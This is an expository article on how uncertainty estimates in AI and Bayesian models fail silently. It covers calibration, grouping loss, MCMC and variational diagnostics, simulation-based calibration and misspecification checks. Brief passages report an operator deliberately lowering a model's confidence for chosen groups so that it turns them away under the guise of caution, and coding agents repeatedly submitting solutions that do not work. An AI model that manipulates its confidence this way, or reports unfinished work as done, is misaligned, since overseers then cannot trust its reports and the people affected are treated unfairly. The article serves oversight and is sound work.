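# Detecting when an AI system's uncertainty estimates have silently failed

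## What an uncertainty estimate promises, and what silent failure means

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with how far to trust a prediction. A system that does it returns each answer with an uncertainty estimate, which is a number or distribution describing how likely the answer is to be wrong. People or other software use the estimate to decide when to rely on the answer. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives two typical cases. A self-driving car in dense fog slows down or stops when its uncertainty is high, and a diagnostic program that is unsure whether a tumour is benign passes the case to a radiologist. Both safeguards fail if the estimate is too low, because the car keeps its speed and the radiologist never sees the scan.

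A wrong estimate can look exactly like a right one. To say when that happens, and what could expose it, takes a few definitions.

### Where the numbers come from

The simplest uncertainty estimate is a predictive probability. An image classifier may give a photograph a probability of 0.90 for "dog", 0.07 for "wolf" and 0.03 for "fox", and the largest of these serves as its confidence. Language models have several kinds of uncertainty estimate. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model assigns to the text it generates, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. One of these can be reliable while another is not, so a claim about a language model's uncertainty has to specify which one it refers to.

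Bayesian statistics reaches a predictive probability by a longer route. It starts from a prior, a set of probabilities for the hypotheses before any data arrive, and uses Bayes' rule to turn it into a posterior, the probabilities of the same hypotheses given the data. Someone who thinks a coin equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and then sees three heads in a row, should end with a posterior of 8/9 on "two-headed". The prediction averages over what remains possible, so the next toss has a 17/18 chance of heads. In a Bayesian neural network the hypotheses are settings $w$ of the network's weights. With training data $D$, the probability of answer $y$ to input $x$ is

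$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw .$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. A popular substitute is the deep ensemble. Engineers train several networks (often five) on the same task from different random starting points, average their probabilities, and treat disagreement among the networks as uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls deep ensembles the field's de facto gold standard.

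Disagreement between networks matters because an average can hide it. The average chance that a scan shows a tumour is 50% whether two networks both give 50% or one gives 99% and the other 1%. When both give 50%, they treat the scan as ambiguous, and the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness in the outcome itself. When they disagree, they have learned different things about such scans, and the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge that more data or a better model could reduce. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the networks' individual predictions. It is 0 bits for the pair that agrees and about 0.92 bits for the pair that disagrees. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the split is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending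 on the model and the features it receives. The measure also misses mistakes that all the networks share, because it is zero when they agree.

All of these numbers come from training data, and the data a system meets later may differ. This is distribution shift, and it has several forms:

- Covariate shift: the inputs change while the rule linking inputs to correct answers stays the same. In symbols, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Mundane faults also produce it, such as a temperature module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit.
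- Label shift: the answers change in frequency, but each answer goes with the same kind of input as before. The example in *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) is a disease that prevention makes rarer while its clinical signs stay the same.
- Concept shift: the rule itself changes. If doctors lower the threshold for high blood pressure, the same reading gets a different correct label.

Data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and data from another source are out-of-distribution.

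### Calibration and discrimination

An estimate of 90% promises something checkable: of the answers that carry it, 90% should be right. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and frequency, at every level of confidence. To measure it on $N$ test answers, one sorts them into $M$ bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and takes the weighted average of the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error:

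$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 24 are right. The first bin's accuracy is 0.8, so its confidence is off by 0.1, while the second bin's confidence matches its accuracy. The first bin holds 60% of the answers, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. This figure depends somewhat on how the tester draws the bins.

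Discrimination is a separate property, which is how well the estimate ranks wrong answers above right ones in uncertainty, whatever its absolute level. The common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A system can be well calibrated without ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, and vice versa. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always outputs 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the errors. Conversely, a model that is wrong half the time and assigns 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one would rank them perfectly, but its calibration error would be about 0.485.

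Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, because an engineer who has the correct answers can rescale the numbers. Rescaling that keeps the numbers in the same order doesn't change the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested this on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one constant, consistently reduced calibration error but left the model about as bad as before at choosing which cases to decline. Deep ensembles, which reorder the cases, helped most.

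Shift can also damage a model's predictions and its uncertainty estimates unequally. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), strong noise and blur cut a standard overlap score for a model's image outlines from 0.764 to 0.186, while the AUROC of its uncertainty fell only from 0.765 to 0.655. The remaining uncertainty signal was of limited practical use because most pixels were by then wrong, leaving few correct ones to separate from the rest.

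### A model that outputs 90% every time

Consider a model that attaches 90% to every answer. On familiar cases 98% of its answers are right, and on unfamiliar cases 66% are. Three quarters of the test cases are familiar, so its accuracy is

$$0.75 \times 0.98 + 0.25 \times 0.66 = 0.90 .$$

Every answer falls into the same bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the expected calibration error is zero, the best possible score.

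Now suppose the mix of cases changes, but the model and its accuracy on each kind of case stay the same. If a share $u$ of the cases is unfamiliar, accuracy is $0.98 - 0.32u$, while confidence stays at 0.90. When every case is unfamiliar, accuracy is 66% and the calibration error is 0.24. Someone who relied on the 90% confidence would have planned for 100 errors in a thousand answers and would get 340.

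The fault was there on the day of the test. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study it under the name of grouping loss, the error that arises when cases with the same confidence have different true chances of being right. Their medical illustration is a group of people to whom a calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6. Sixty per cent of the group have cancer, but it could consist of one subgroup in which everyone does and another in which 20% do. The expected squared error of a probability splits into three parts: calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. If familiarity is all that separates the cases, the 90% model has

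$$0.09 = 0 + 0.0192 + 0.0708 .$$

A calibration test measures only the part that is zero. The other part, 0.0192, is the variance of the true accuracy around 0.90, and it becomes miscalibration when the mix of cases changes. A tester can find this variance only by grouping the cases by something other than confidence. Perez-Lebel and colleagues partition the inputs into regions and compare accuracy between them. This gives a lower bound on the variance, because it misses variation within each region.

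Real systems have this structure too. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports the results of a standard tree-based classifier by population group. For one group, average confidence was 0.561 and accuracy was 0.544; for another, confidence was 0.560 and accuracy was 0.482. Across groups, overconfidence ranged from 0.017 to 0.116. The same model would therefore have had a different overall calibration error on a survey with a different mix of respondents. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found substantial grouping loss in language models.

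An uncertainty estimate has failed silently when it has become wrong and neither the estimate nor the routine checks show it. The 90% model fails this way once the unfamiliar cases take over, because its average confidence has not changed and its recorded calibration error is still zero. Whether a failure is silent depends on the checks in place. A team that marked fifty answers a week would find about 33 right instead of the expected 45, so the failure would no longer be silent. The estimate can also become too low. If every case becomes familiar, the model is right 98% of the time but still reports 90% confidence, which leads to unnecessary caution.

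In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) use "silent failure" more narrowly, to mean a single wrong prediction made with high confidence. By that definition, the 90% model already fails silently on one answer in ten during testing, when its stated confidence is still correct on average. They therefore treat preventing such errors as separate from calibration. A 90% figure allows for some confident errors, so someone deciding whether to keep trusting it needs to know whether the estimate itself is still accurate.

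*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested land-use classifiers for satellite images, built on 16 pre-trained image networks. On clean images, average accuracy was about 0.84 and calibration error was between 0.03 and 0.04. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, accuracy fell to 0.15 and calibration error ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, almost always because the classifiers were overconfident. Poor accuracy is to be expected under solid cloud, but sound confidence estimates would have fallen along with accuracy.

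### Four sources of failure

An overconfident number can have quite different causes, and they call for different tests and different repairs.

One is wrong computation, where the algorithm meant to find a Bayesian model's posterior may return something else. Gillis and Trappenberg describe how common approximations for neural networks settle around one good setting of the weights and ignore others that explain the data differently, which makes epistemic uncertainty too small. A better algorithm or more computation can fix this. Testing for it requires no data from the field, because the test compares the algorithm's output with the model's mathematics.

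Even a correctly computed uncertainty estimate can mislead if the model is wrong. A model is misspecified when the true process is not among the hypotheses it can represent. For example, if the truth is a curve and every hypothesis is a straight line, more data will concentrate the posterior on the best straight line. Epistemic uncertainty then shrinks towards zero even though the predictions are still wrong.

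Changed data can spoil an estimate that was sound when engineers checked it, as the cloud did to the satellite classifiers.

The remaining source is corruption that is either deliberate or selected for. Rabanser shows that an operator can lower a model's confidence for chosen groups of people while overall performance stays high. The system then turns those people away and appears to be acting out of caution. Training or selection can also corrupt the estimates unintentionally by rewarding the wrong thing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model scores higher by guessing.

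These sources overlap. The 90% model fails because the data changed, but it was vulnerable to that change because its confidence never separated familiar from unfamiliar cases. Rabanser and Papernot face the same difficulty in their error budget, which bounds how far a model falls short of an ideal choice of cases to answer. Its terms cover label noise, the model's limits, poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that combines imperfect training with distribution shift. They concede that the terms interact, so it is hard to attribute a shortfall to a single cause. A diagnostic that rules out one source is still useful, but it does not rule out the others.

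### Who has to notice

An overseer is the person, team or separate system that decides whether to rely on an AI system. Overseers can check the system from outside by marking a sample of its answers, or by comparing incoming inputs with the training data without using the model. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into a model, which they call "filters", from "wrappers", which are secondary algorithms placed around it. A filter needs little extra computation, but its performance is tied to that of the model it is meant to check.

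Some evidence suggests that checking inputs directly detects distribution shift better than checking the model's own uncertainty scores. *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* (Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues, 2022) compared uncertainty scores on seven tabular datasets. A simple measure of each input's distance from its nearest training examples, which doesn't use the model at all, detected shift with an accuracy of 0.956. The epistemic score of a deep ensemble reached 0.932, and most of the other scores did worse. The margin over the ensemble is small, and the datasets are few. People overseeing language models often have no published calibration figure to start from. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

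A deferential agent, meaning an AI system designed to ask, wait or obey when it is unsure what people want, is in a harder position. A simple version acts when its confidence is above some threshold and asks otherwise. The 90% model would never ask with a threshold of 80% and would always ask with a threshold of 95%. Neither threshold makes it ask more often when the cases become unfamiliar, because the decision to ask depends on the same confidence that has become unreliable. Any self-check computed from the confidence alone receives the same series of 0.90s before and after the change, so it must return the same result.

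Repeating the work does not necessarily expose a silent failure. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran coding agents five times on each of 50 programming tasks. On 19 of the tasks, GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, submitted a solution in all five runs but never solved the problem. An observer who took consistent submission as a sign of competence would have missed all 19 failures.

Some uncertainty estimates do respond to unfamiliar inputs. The segmentation model's uncertainty still ranked errors better than chance when its outlines were badly wrong. But the researchers learned this by comparing the uncertainty with correct answers, which an agent working alone does not have.

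## Checks on whether a Bayesian posterior was computed correctly

Tests of whether a posterior was computed correctly can be run without knowing the true answers in real-world use. They are necessary because fitting software nearly always returns a distribution with a mean and an interval, even when the fit has failed.

Statisticians treat such tests as part of a larger routine. *Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) separates Bayesian inference, which is only the calculation of a posterior, from the wider work of building, fitting, checking and comparing models. Before fitting a model, analysts simulate data from the prior to see whether the model's assumptions produce plausible values. During fitting, they decide how long to run the algorithm and try it on simulated data whose true parameters they know. Afterwards, they compare the model's predictions with the real data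 and measure how much the conclusions depend on the prior or on a few observations. If a step fails, they may return to an earlier one. The book that grew out of this work, *Bayesian Workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2026), divides the routine into a statistical part and a computational part, the second of which covers whether an algorithm found the posterior that the stated model implies.

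### Chains that should agree

Most posteriors are too complicated to calculate directly, so software draws samples from them, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The algorithm starts at some parameter value, proposes another, and accepts or rejects the proposal with a probability that depends on how plausible the two values are under the prior and the data. It needs only the ratio of the two plausibilities, so it can avoid the integral that makes the posterior hard to compute. Theory usually guarantees only that an infinitely long chain of these values will spend time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) warn in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that the behaviour of a finite chain can be "almost arbitrarily bad".

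The most common check, R-hat, compares several chains started from scattered points. The analyst cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, which exposes a chain that is still drifting. For $M$ half-chains of $N$ draws each, with means $\bar\theta_m$, variances $s_m^2$ and overall mean $\bar\theta$,

$$B = \frac{N}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\bar\theta_m-\bar\theta)^2, \qquad W=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}s_m^2, \qquad \hat R=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W+\frac{1}{N}B}{W}} .$$

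$W$ measures the spread within chains and $B$ the spread between them. If the chains have all explored the same distribution, $\hat R$ is close to 1.

Analysts long accepted R-hat values up to 1.1, but Vehtari and colleagues recommend a limit of 1.01. If one of four 1,000-draw chains sits a full standard deviation away from the other three, R-hat is only about 1.10, so the old limit might miss the problem. The new limit catches a displacement of about 0.3 standard deviations.

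The older formula can also miss differences in spread between chains. In Vehtari and colleagues' simulations, one chain in four had a third of the variance of the others, and the older R-hat stayed well under 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. Such a chain misses the tails of the posterior, which matter most for an uncertainty estimate. Their revised version replaces the draws with their ranks, computes a second R-hat on each draw's distance from the median, and reports the larger of the two. They acknowledge that this version can be defeated too. Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, still call the diagnosis of convergence "an essentially unsolved problem". They compare the chains quantile by quantile, which detects some failures that other versions miss. But no version can reveal a region that every chain has missed,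 because the chains then agree with one another, just as the networks in a deep ensemble agree when they share a mistake.

Chains can also agree and still contain too little information, because each draw resembles the one before. The effective sample size is roughly the number of independent draws that would estimate the posterior mean equally well:

$$S_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{NM}{1+2\sum_{t\ge 1}\rho_t},$$

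where $\rho_t$ is the correlation between draws $t$ steps apart. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.9 that decays geometrically with distance, the denominator is 19, and 4,000 draws carry as much information as about 210 independent ones. Vehtari and colleagues ask for at least 400, at which point the sampling error in the posterior mean is about 5% of the posterior's standard deviation. They also recommend a separate figure for the tails, the lower of the effective sample sizes at the 5% and 95% quantiles, since a chain may explore the centre well and the extremes badly. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida (2026), in *Sampling the Funnel*, add a caution for newer samplers. The standard estimators assume that a chain would look statistically the same if run backwards, and several recent algorithms lack this property.

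Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samplers, which the popular statistics program Stan uses, provide a more direct warning. They treat the parameter value as a ball rolling over a landscape that is low where the posterior is high. They give the ball a random push, follow its path in small steps and propose the end point as the next sample. An exact path would conserve energy, so if the computed energy changes by more than a large threshold, the software records a divergent transition.

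Divergences tend to occur where the posterior curves sharply. The classic example is the funnel in hierarchical models, where each group (such as the patients of one hospital) has its own parameter and the groups share a population spread $\tau$. When $\tau$ is near zero, the group parameters must lie close together, so the posterior narrows to a neck. A step size that suits the wide part of the funnel is too coarse for the neck. As Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida point out, a chain that stays in the wide part can look well mixed on ordinary plots, which hides the bias from missing the neck. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) calls divergences "extremely sensitive identifiers" of regions like the neck, because the simulated path becomes unstable once it enters one. Some divergences are false alarms, so *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) recommends plotting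 where the divergent paths fall. If they are distributed like the other paths, they are probably harmless, but a cluster points to a region that the sampler cannot explore.

### Approximations without chains

Sampling is often too slow for large models, so analysts settle for an approximation. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. It tends to understate the posterior's spread, and the search can also go wrong. In *The Curious Case of the Default Settings*, Andersen, Bersson and Broderick (2026) tested three popular packages on a problem with one parameter and a normal posterior, which the approximating family could match exactly. With its default settings, PyMC, one of the three, gave a standard deviation that was off by about 5% for millions of iterations. Another, TensorFlow Probability, can fail silently on parameters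 with a restricted range, such as those that must be positive. Unless the user supplies a transformation, the search may finish and return a nonsensical answer.

If an approximation to a normal posterior has the right centre but half the correct standard deviation, its 90% interval extends only 0.82 correct standard deviations to each side (1.645 × 0.5) and contains the true value 59% of the time. R-hat can't detect this error because it measures whether batches of draws agree with one another, and four batches of independent draws from the same approximation will agree closely even when the approximation is wrong.

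The Pareto k-hat diagnostic compares the approximation with the posterior itself. For each draw $\theta_s$ from an approximation with density $q$, the analyst computes the importance ratio

$$r_s=\frac{p(\theta_s)\,p(y\mid\theta_s)}{q(\theta_s)},$$

which is the prior times the likelihood of the data $y$, divided by the density under the approximation. If $q$ is too narrow, a few outlying draws have enormous ratios. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest ratios (about 95 of them when there are 1,000 draws). Its shape parameter $k$ measures how heavy the tail is. Below 0.5 the ratios have finite variance, and at 1 or above they do not even have a finite mean. The software should issue a warning if the estimate, $\hat k$, exceeds 0.7. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018)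 applied the diagnostic to variational inference.

For the half-width approximation, theory gives $k = 1-0.5^2 = 0.75$, just above the warning threshold. With 60% of the correct spread, $k$ is 0.64 and there should be no warning, although the 90% intervals cover only about 68%. This is consistent with the threshold's purpose, which is to mark where an analyst can no longer repair the results by weighting each draw by its ratio. At 0.64 the weighted results are usable, but passing the check doesn't show that the raw intervals are accurate. $\hat k$ also can't reveal a second peak of the posterior that none of the draws has reached.

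### Simulation-based calibration

A more demanding test is to run the whole fitting procedure on problems whose answers the analyst knows. A single trial proves little, since a correct 90% interval should miss the true value one time in ten. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, therefore repeat the exercise over the whole range of the prior:

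1. Draw a "true" parameter value $\tilde\theta$ from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set $\tilde y$ from the model with that value.
3. Fit the model to $\tilde y$ and take $L$ draws $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_L$ from the computed posterior.
4. Record the rank of the true value, $r=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb{1}[\theta_l<\tilde\theta]$, which is the number of draws below it.
5. Repeat many times and test whether the ranks are uniform over the integers from 0 to $L$.

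If the computed posterior is correct, the ranks should be uniform. Steps 1 and 2 produce the same distribution of pairs as drawing the data first and then a parameter from the correct posterior given those data. The true value is therefore distributed like one more posterior draw, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the computed draws.

The half-width approximation clearly fails this check. Suppose the analyst runs 1,000 repetitions and sorts the ranks into 20 bins. If the posterior were correct, each bin should hold about 50 ranks, and 99% of the counts should fall between about 33 and 69. Because the approximation's draws have half the correct spread, the true value often lies beyond nearly all of them. The histogram is therefore U-shaped, with about 205 ranks in each of the lowest and highest bins and only 25 in each of the middle ones. The shape also indicates what went wrong,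 since a posterior that is too wide gives a hump in the middle and draws that are too low push the ranks up. Correlated draws from a chain also pile up ranks at both ends, so analysts have to thin the chain before ranking.

This test works for any algorithm that produces draws, including those with no chains to compare, but the analyst must fit the model hundreds of times.

### A method that ignores the data

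An algorithm that doesn't use the data and returns the prior unchanged produces uniform ranks, because its draws and the true value both come from the prior. Its 90% intervals also cover 90% of true values. It is calibrated but uninformative, like the classifier that always outputs 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.

Many researchers thought simulation-based calibration was inherently unable to detect an algorithm that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, showed that this failure comes from ranking only the parameters. The true value tends to be above the prior draws when the simulated data are high and below them when the data are low, so the two errors cancel in the overall histogram. Their remedy is to rank a test quantity that depends on the data as well as the parameters,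 and they recommend the likelihood $p(\tilde y\mid\theta)$. The parameter that generated the data usually explains them better than a random draw from the prior does. With a standard normal prior and a single observation whose noise has standard deviation 1, the true parameter has the higher likelihood about 70% of the time. If the draws came from the correct posterior, the figure would be 50%.

Modrák and colleagues experimented with a two-parameter normal model and three data points. Ranking the likelihood took a handful of simulations to detect a program that returned the prior unchanged, and about 20 to detect one that skipped a data point. Ranking the likelihood also detected an approximation that had the right distribution for each parameter but ignored the correlation between them, an error that common forms of variational inference make by design. Ranking the parameters one at a time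 showed nothing wrong.

They also prove that for any difference between the computed and the correct posterior, some data-dependent test quantity would show it. The quantity in their proof is the ratio of the two densities, which can't be computed without the correct posterior, so the result is of limited practical use. In practice, sensitivity depends on the quantity chosen and the number of simulations. When a program skipped one data point out of 20, the joint likelihood showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the skipped point alone revealed the problem fairly quickly, but an analyst would have had to think of testing it.

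### Testing near the real data

Simulation-based calibration averages over the whole prior, much of which may be irrelevant to the real data. If an algorithm fails only in a small region, the average can hide the failure, even when the real data point to that region. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, instead test the algorithm on parameter values that are plausible given the real data. They fit the real data $y_{\mathrm{obs}}$, draw $\theta'$ from the resulting posterior, and simulate new data $y$ from $\theta'$. They then refit the model to $y_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and $y$ together and rank $\theta'$ among the draws from the new posterior. If the computation is correct, the ranks should again be uniform, because the posterior from the first data set acts as the prior for the second.

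Their first case study is a hierarchical model with 50 groups of five observations, written in two mathematically equivalent ways. The ordinary version of the test, with 500 repetitions, showed no problem with either, but posterior calibration found errors in each on different data. With widely separated groups and precise measurements, the version that describes each group as an offset from the population mean misjudged the population's mean and spread. With similar groups and noisy measurements, the version that describes each group directly overestimated the spread between groups. R-hat and divergences also gave warnings for the faulty version each time, but they do not show the direction or size of the error.

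In the second case, by contrast, the ordinary test suggested a fault, while the posterior test found none near the real data. The model described lynx and hare numbers and was fitted to fur-trade records from 1900 to 1920. The problem came from parameter combinations that the prior allowed but the records ruled out. The posterior test was also faster, taking 2.5 hours for 500 repetitions, while the ordinary test took 6.5 hours for 250.

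The third case is the most relevant to AI systems because the algorithm was a neural network trained to output posteriors directly, and such networks have no equivalent of R-hat. Säilynoja and colleagues trained one network for each of two models of human decision-making, and both networks passed the ordinary test. On two real data sets, one network showed at most minor faults, but the other was badly miscalibrated on one parameter on both data sets.

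Posterior calibration is awkward because the algorithm under test also supplies the starting draws. Säilynoja and colleagues argue that a biased algorithm is very unlikely to be biased in a way that stays consistent as data are added. Their argument seems reasonable for accidental errors, but it is not a proof, and they describe passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting the result.

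### Widening intervals that are too narrow

An analyst who finds a fault may have no better algorithm to switch to. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) use the simulations to correct the approximation. For each simulated data set, they subtract the approximation's mean from the true value and divide by the approximation's standard deviation. These z-scores should have a standard deviation of 1. If the approximation is half as wide as it should be, their standard deviation is 2, so the analyst doubles the width of the posterior computed from the real data.

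In a test where Cai and colleagues deliberately made a posterior three times too narrow, the method gave a widening factor of 3.08, and the corrected 90% intervals covered 91% of true values. For a textbook hierarchical model of coaching effects in eight schools, which they fitted by variational inference, the factor was 2.48. Doubling the approximation's width would have been enough to match the correct width, but its centre was also off by varying amounts, and the extra width made up for that. The correction therefore restores coverage on average over the prior, for one quantity at a time, but does not recover the correct posterior.

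Cai and colleagues show that drawing the true values from the posterior to focus the correction on the relevant region, while leaving the other steps unchanged, makes a correct posterior wrong. With a standard normal prior and one observation $y$ whose noise has standard deviation 1, the exact posterior has mean $y/2$ and standard deviation 0.71. The procedure changes these to $3y/4$ and 0.61, so the result is misplaced and overconfident. Posterior calibration avoids the error because it keeps the real data in the second fit as well. Cai and colleagues expect the procedure to work better for hierarchical models with many groups, where the groups act as repetitions.

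### A correct fit of a wrong model

Passing these checks is evidence that the algorithm fitted the stated model correctly, but not that the model is true, because every simulated data set comes from the model. Modrák and colleagues note that the simulations carry no information about how the process behind the real data differs from the model's assumptions.

Suppose a sensor takes ten independent readings, and a software fault logs each one ten times. The analyst's model treats the log as 100 independent readings, each with a noise standard deviation of 1. With a standard normal prior, the computed posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.1, when it should be about 0.3 for ten readings. Its 90% intervals contain the true value only about 40% of the time. R-hat is 1.00, since the chains agree on the posterior that the model implies. The ranks are uniform in both versions of simulation-based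 calibration, because the simulated readings are independent, as the model assumes. Recalibration would not change the width of the intervals. The analyst could find the fault with a posterior predictive check, which compares the real log with logs simulated from the fitted model. None of the simulated logs would contain every value ten times.

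## Checks on whether a Bayesian model fits the data

The model of the duplicated sensor log passes every computational check even though it is wrong. Tesso and Vehtari (2026) point out in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* that a Bayesian model rarely matches the process that produced the data exactly, so an analyst has to ask whether the model is adequate and which parts need improving. The posterior doesn't show this, because it covers only the hypotheses in the model, and their probabilities add up to one even if all of them are bad.

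### Confidence in the least wrong hypothesis

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but an analyst considers only two possibilities, a 50% or an 80% chance of heads, and starts with equal probabilities for both. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the posterior odds are about 4,700 to 1 in favour of 50%. The analyst is now 99.98% sure of a false hypothesis, and further tosses will tend to increase that confidence.

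The 50% hypothesis wins because it is closer to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true process $p_0$ and a hypothesis $p_\theta$, this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}\!\left[\log\frac{p_0(y)}{p_\theta(y)}\right],$$

the average log-probability per observation that the hypothesis loses compared with the truth. It is 0.0201 for the 50% hypothesis and 0.1046 for the 80% one. Each toss therefore moves the log odds towards the closer hypothesis by 0.0845 on average, and 100 tosses give odds of about $e^{8.45}$.

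The statistician Robert Berk analysed this behaviour in the 1960s. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general version that also covers models with infinitely many parameters, such as unknown curves. The posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth, provided the prior gives enough probability to hypotheses near them and the model is not too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual assumption about the prior is not enough to guarantee this concentration.

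The closest hypothesis may still be right about the quantity of interest. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression that wrongly assumes normal errors can still find the correct curve. But even when an estimate is accurate, its stated uncertainty can be badly wrong.

Suppose an analyst estimates a mean from 100 independent measurements, using a model in which the measurements are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, when the true standard deviation is 3. With a flat prior, the posterior is centred on the sample mean and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, but the sample mean actually varies around the true mean with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{100}=0.3$. The nominal 95% interval extends 0.196 to each side, which is only 0.65 of that 0.3, so it contains the true mean about 49% of the time. More data wouldn't help, because with 10,000 measurements both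 standard deviations would be ten times smaller and the coverage would still be about 49%.

The general result has the same structure. For large samples, and under regularity conditions, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior of a misspecified model is approximately normal, but that its intervals do not have the coverage they state. Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, set out the two variances involved:

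$$\text{posterior variance}\approx\frac{1}{n}H^{-1},\qquad \text{real variance of the estimate}\approx\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\,I\,H^{-1}.$$

Here $H$ is the average curvature of the log-likelihood for one observation, and $I$ is the variance of its slope, both taken at the closest hypothesis and under the true process. If the model is correct, $H=I$ and the two variances agree. In the example $H=1$ and $I=9$, so the variances are 0.01 and 0.09. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that either variance can be the larger one. If the true standard deviation were 0.5, the same interval would cover the mean 99.99% of the time.

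Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich, because $I$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$, and using it in place of the posterior variance is the sandwich correction. The analyst can estimate $I$ from the data, since it depends on how much the observations really vary. Frazier and colleagues build the correction into the posterior itself. They replace the log-likelihood with

$$-\frac{1}{2n}\,s(\theta)^{\top}\,\hat I(\theta)^{-1}\,s(\theta),$$

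where $s$ is the slope of the log-likelihood over the whole sample and $\hat I$ is an estimate of $I$. In the example, this gives a posterior standard deviation of about 0.3 and restores the coverage to about 95%.

The correction makes the interval the right width for the closest hypothesis, which may not be the quantity the analyst wants. It changes nothing else in the model. In the example, the model's 95% interval for a single new measurement also covers only 49% of cases. Correcting the uncertainty about the mean raises this only to 50%, because the model still assumes noise of 1. An analyst who wants good predictions has to find the fault and change the model.

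### Simulating data before and after the fit

A prior predictive check, done before fitting, tests whether data sets simulated from the prior would look possible to someone who knows the subject. Priors that seem harmless individually can together imply strange data. For example, a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, might have no intercept and a standard normal prior on the effect of each risk factor. The simulated risk would then have a 0.6% chance of being below 2% or above 98% for a patient with two risk factors, and a 31% chance for a patient with 15.

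Such a check uses no real data, so it can't reveal that the real data differ from the simulated data. In the measurement example, the simulated values would have a spread of about 1, which would reveal a problem only to someone who already knew that the spread should be nearer 3.

A posterior predictive check makes the comparison with real data. The analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a replicated data set $y^{\mathrm{rep}}$ from each, and chooses a statistic $T$, such as the mean or the largest value. The output is a plot or a tail probability:

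$$p_{\mathrm{ppc}}=\Pr\{T(y^{\mathrm{rep}})\ge T(y^{\mathrm{obs}})\mid y^{\mathrm{obs}}\}.$$

A value near 0 or 1 means that the fitted model hardly ever reproduces that feature of the data. In the measurement example, the model fails the check on spread because the standard deviations of the replicated data sets nearly all lie between 0.8 and 1.2, while that of the real data is about 3.

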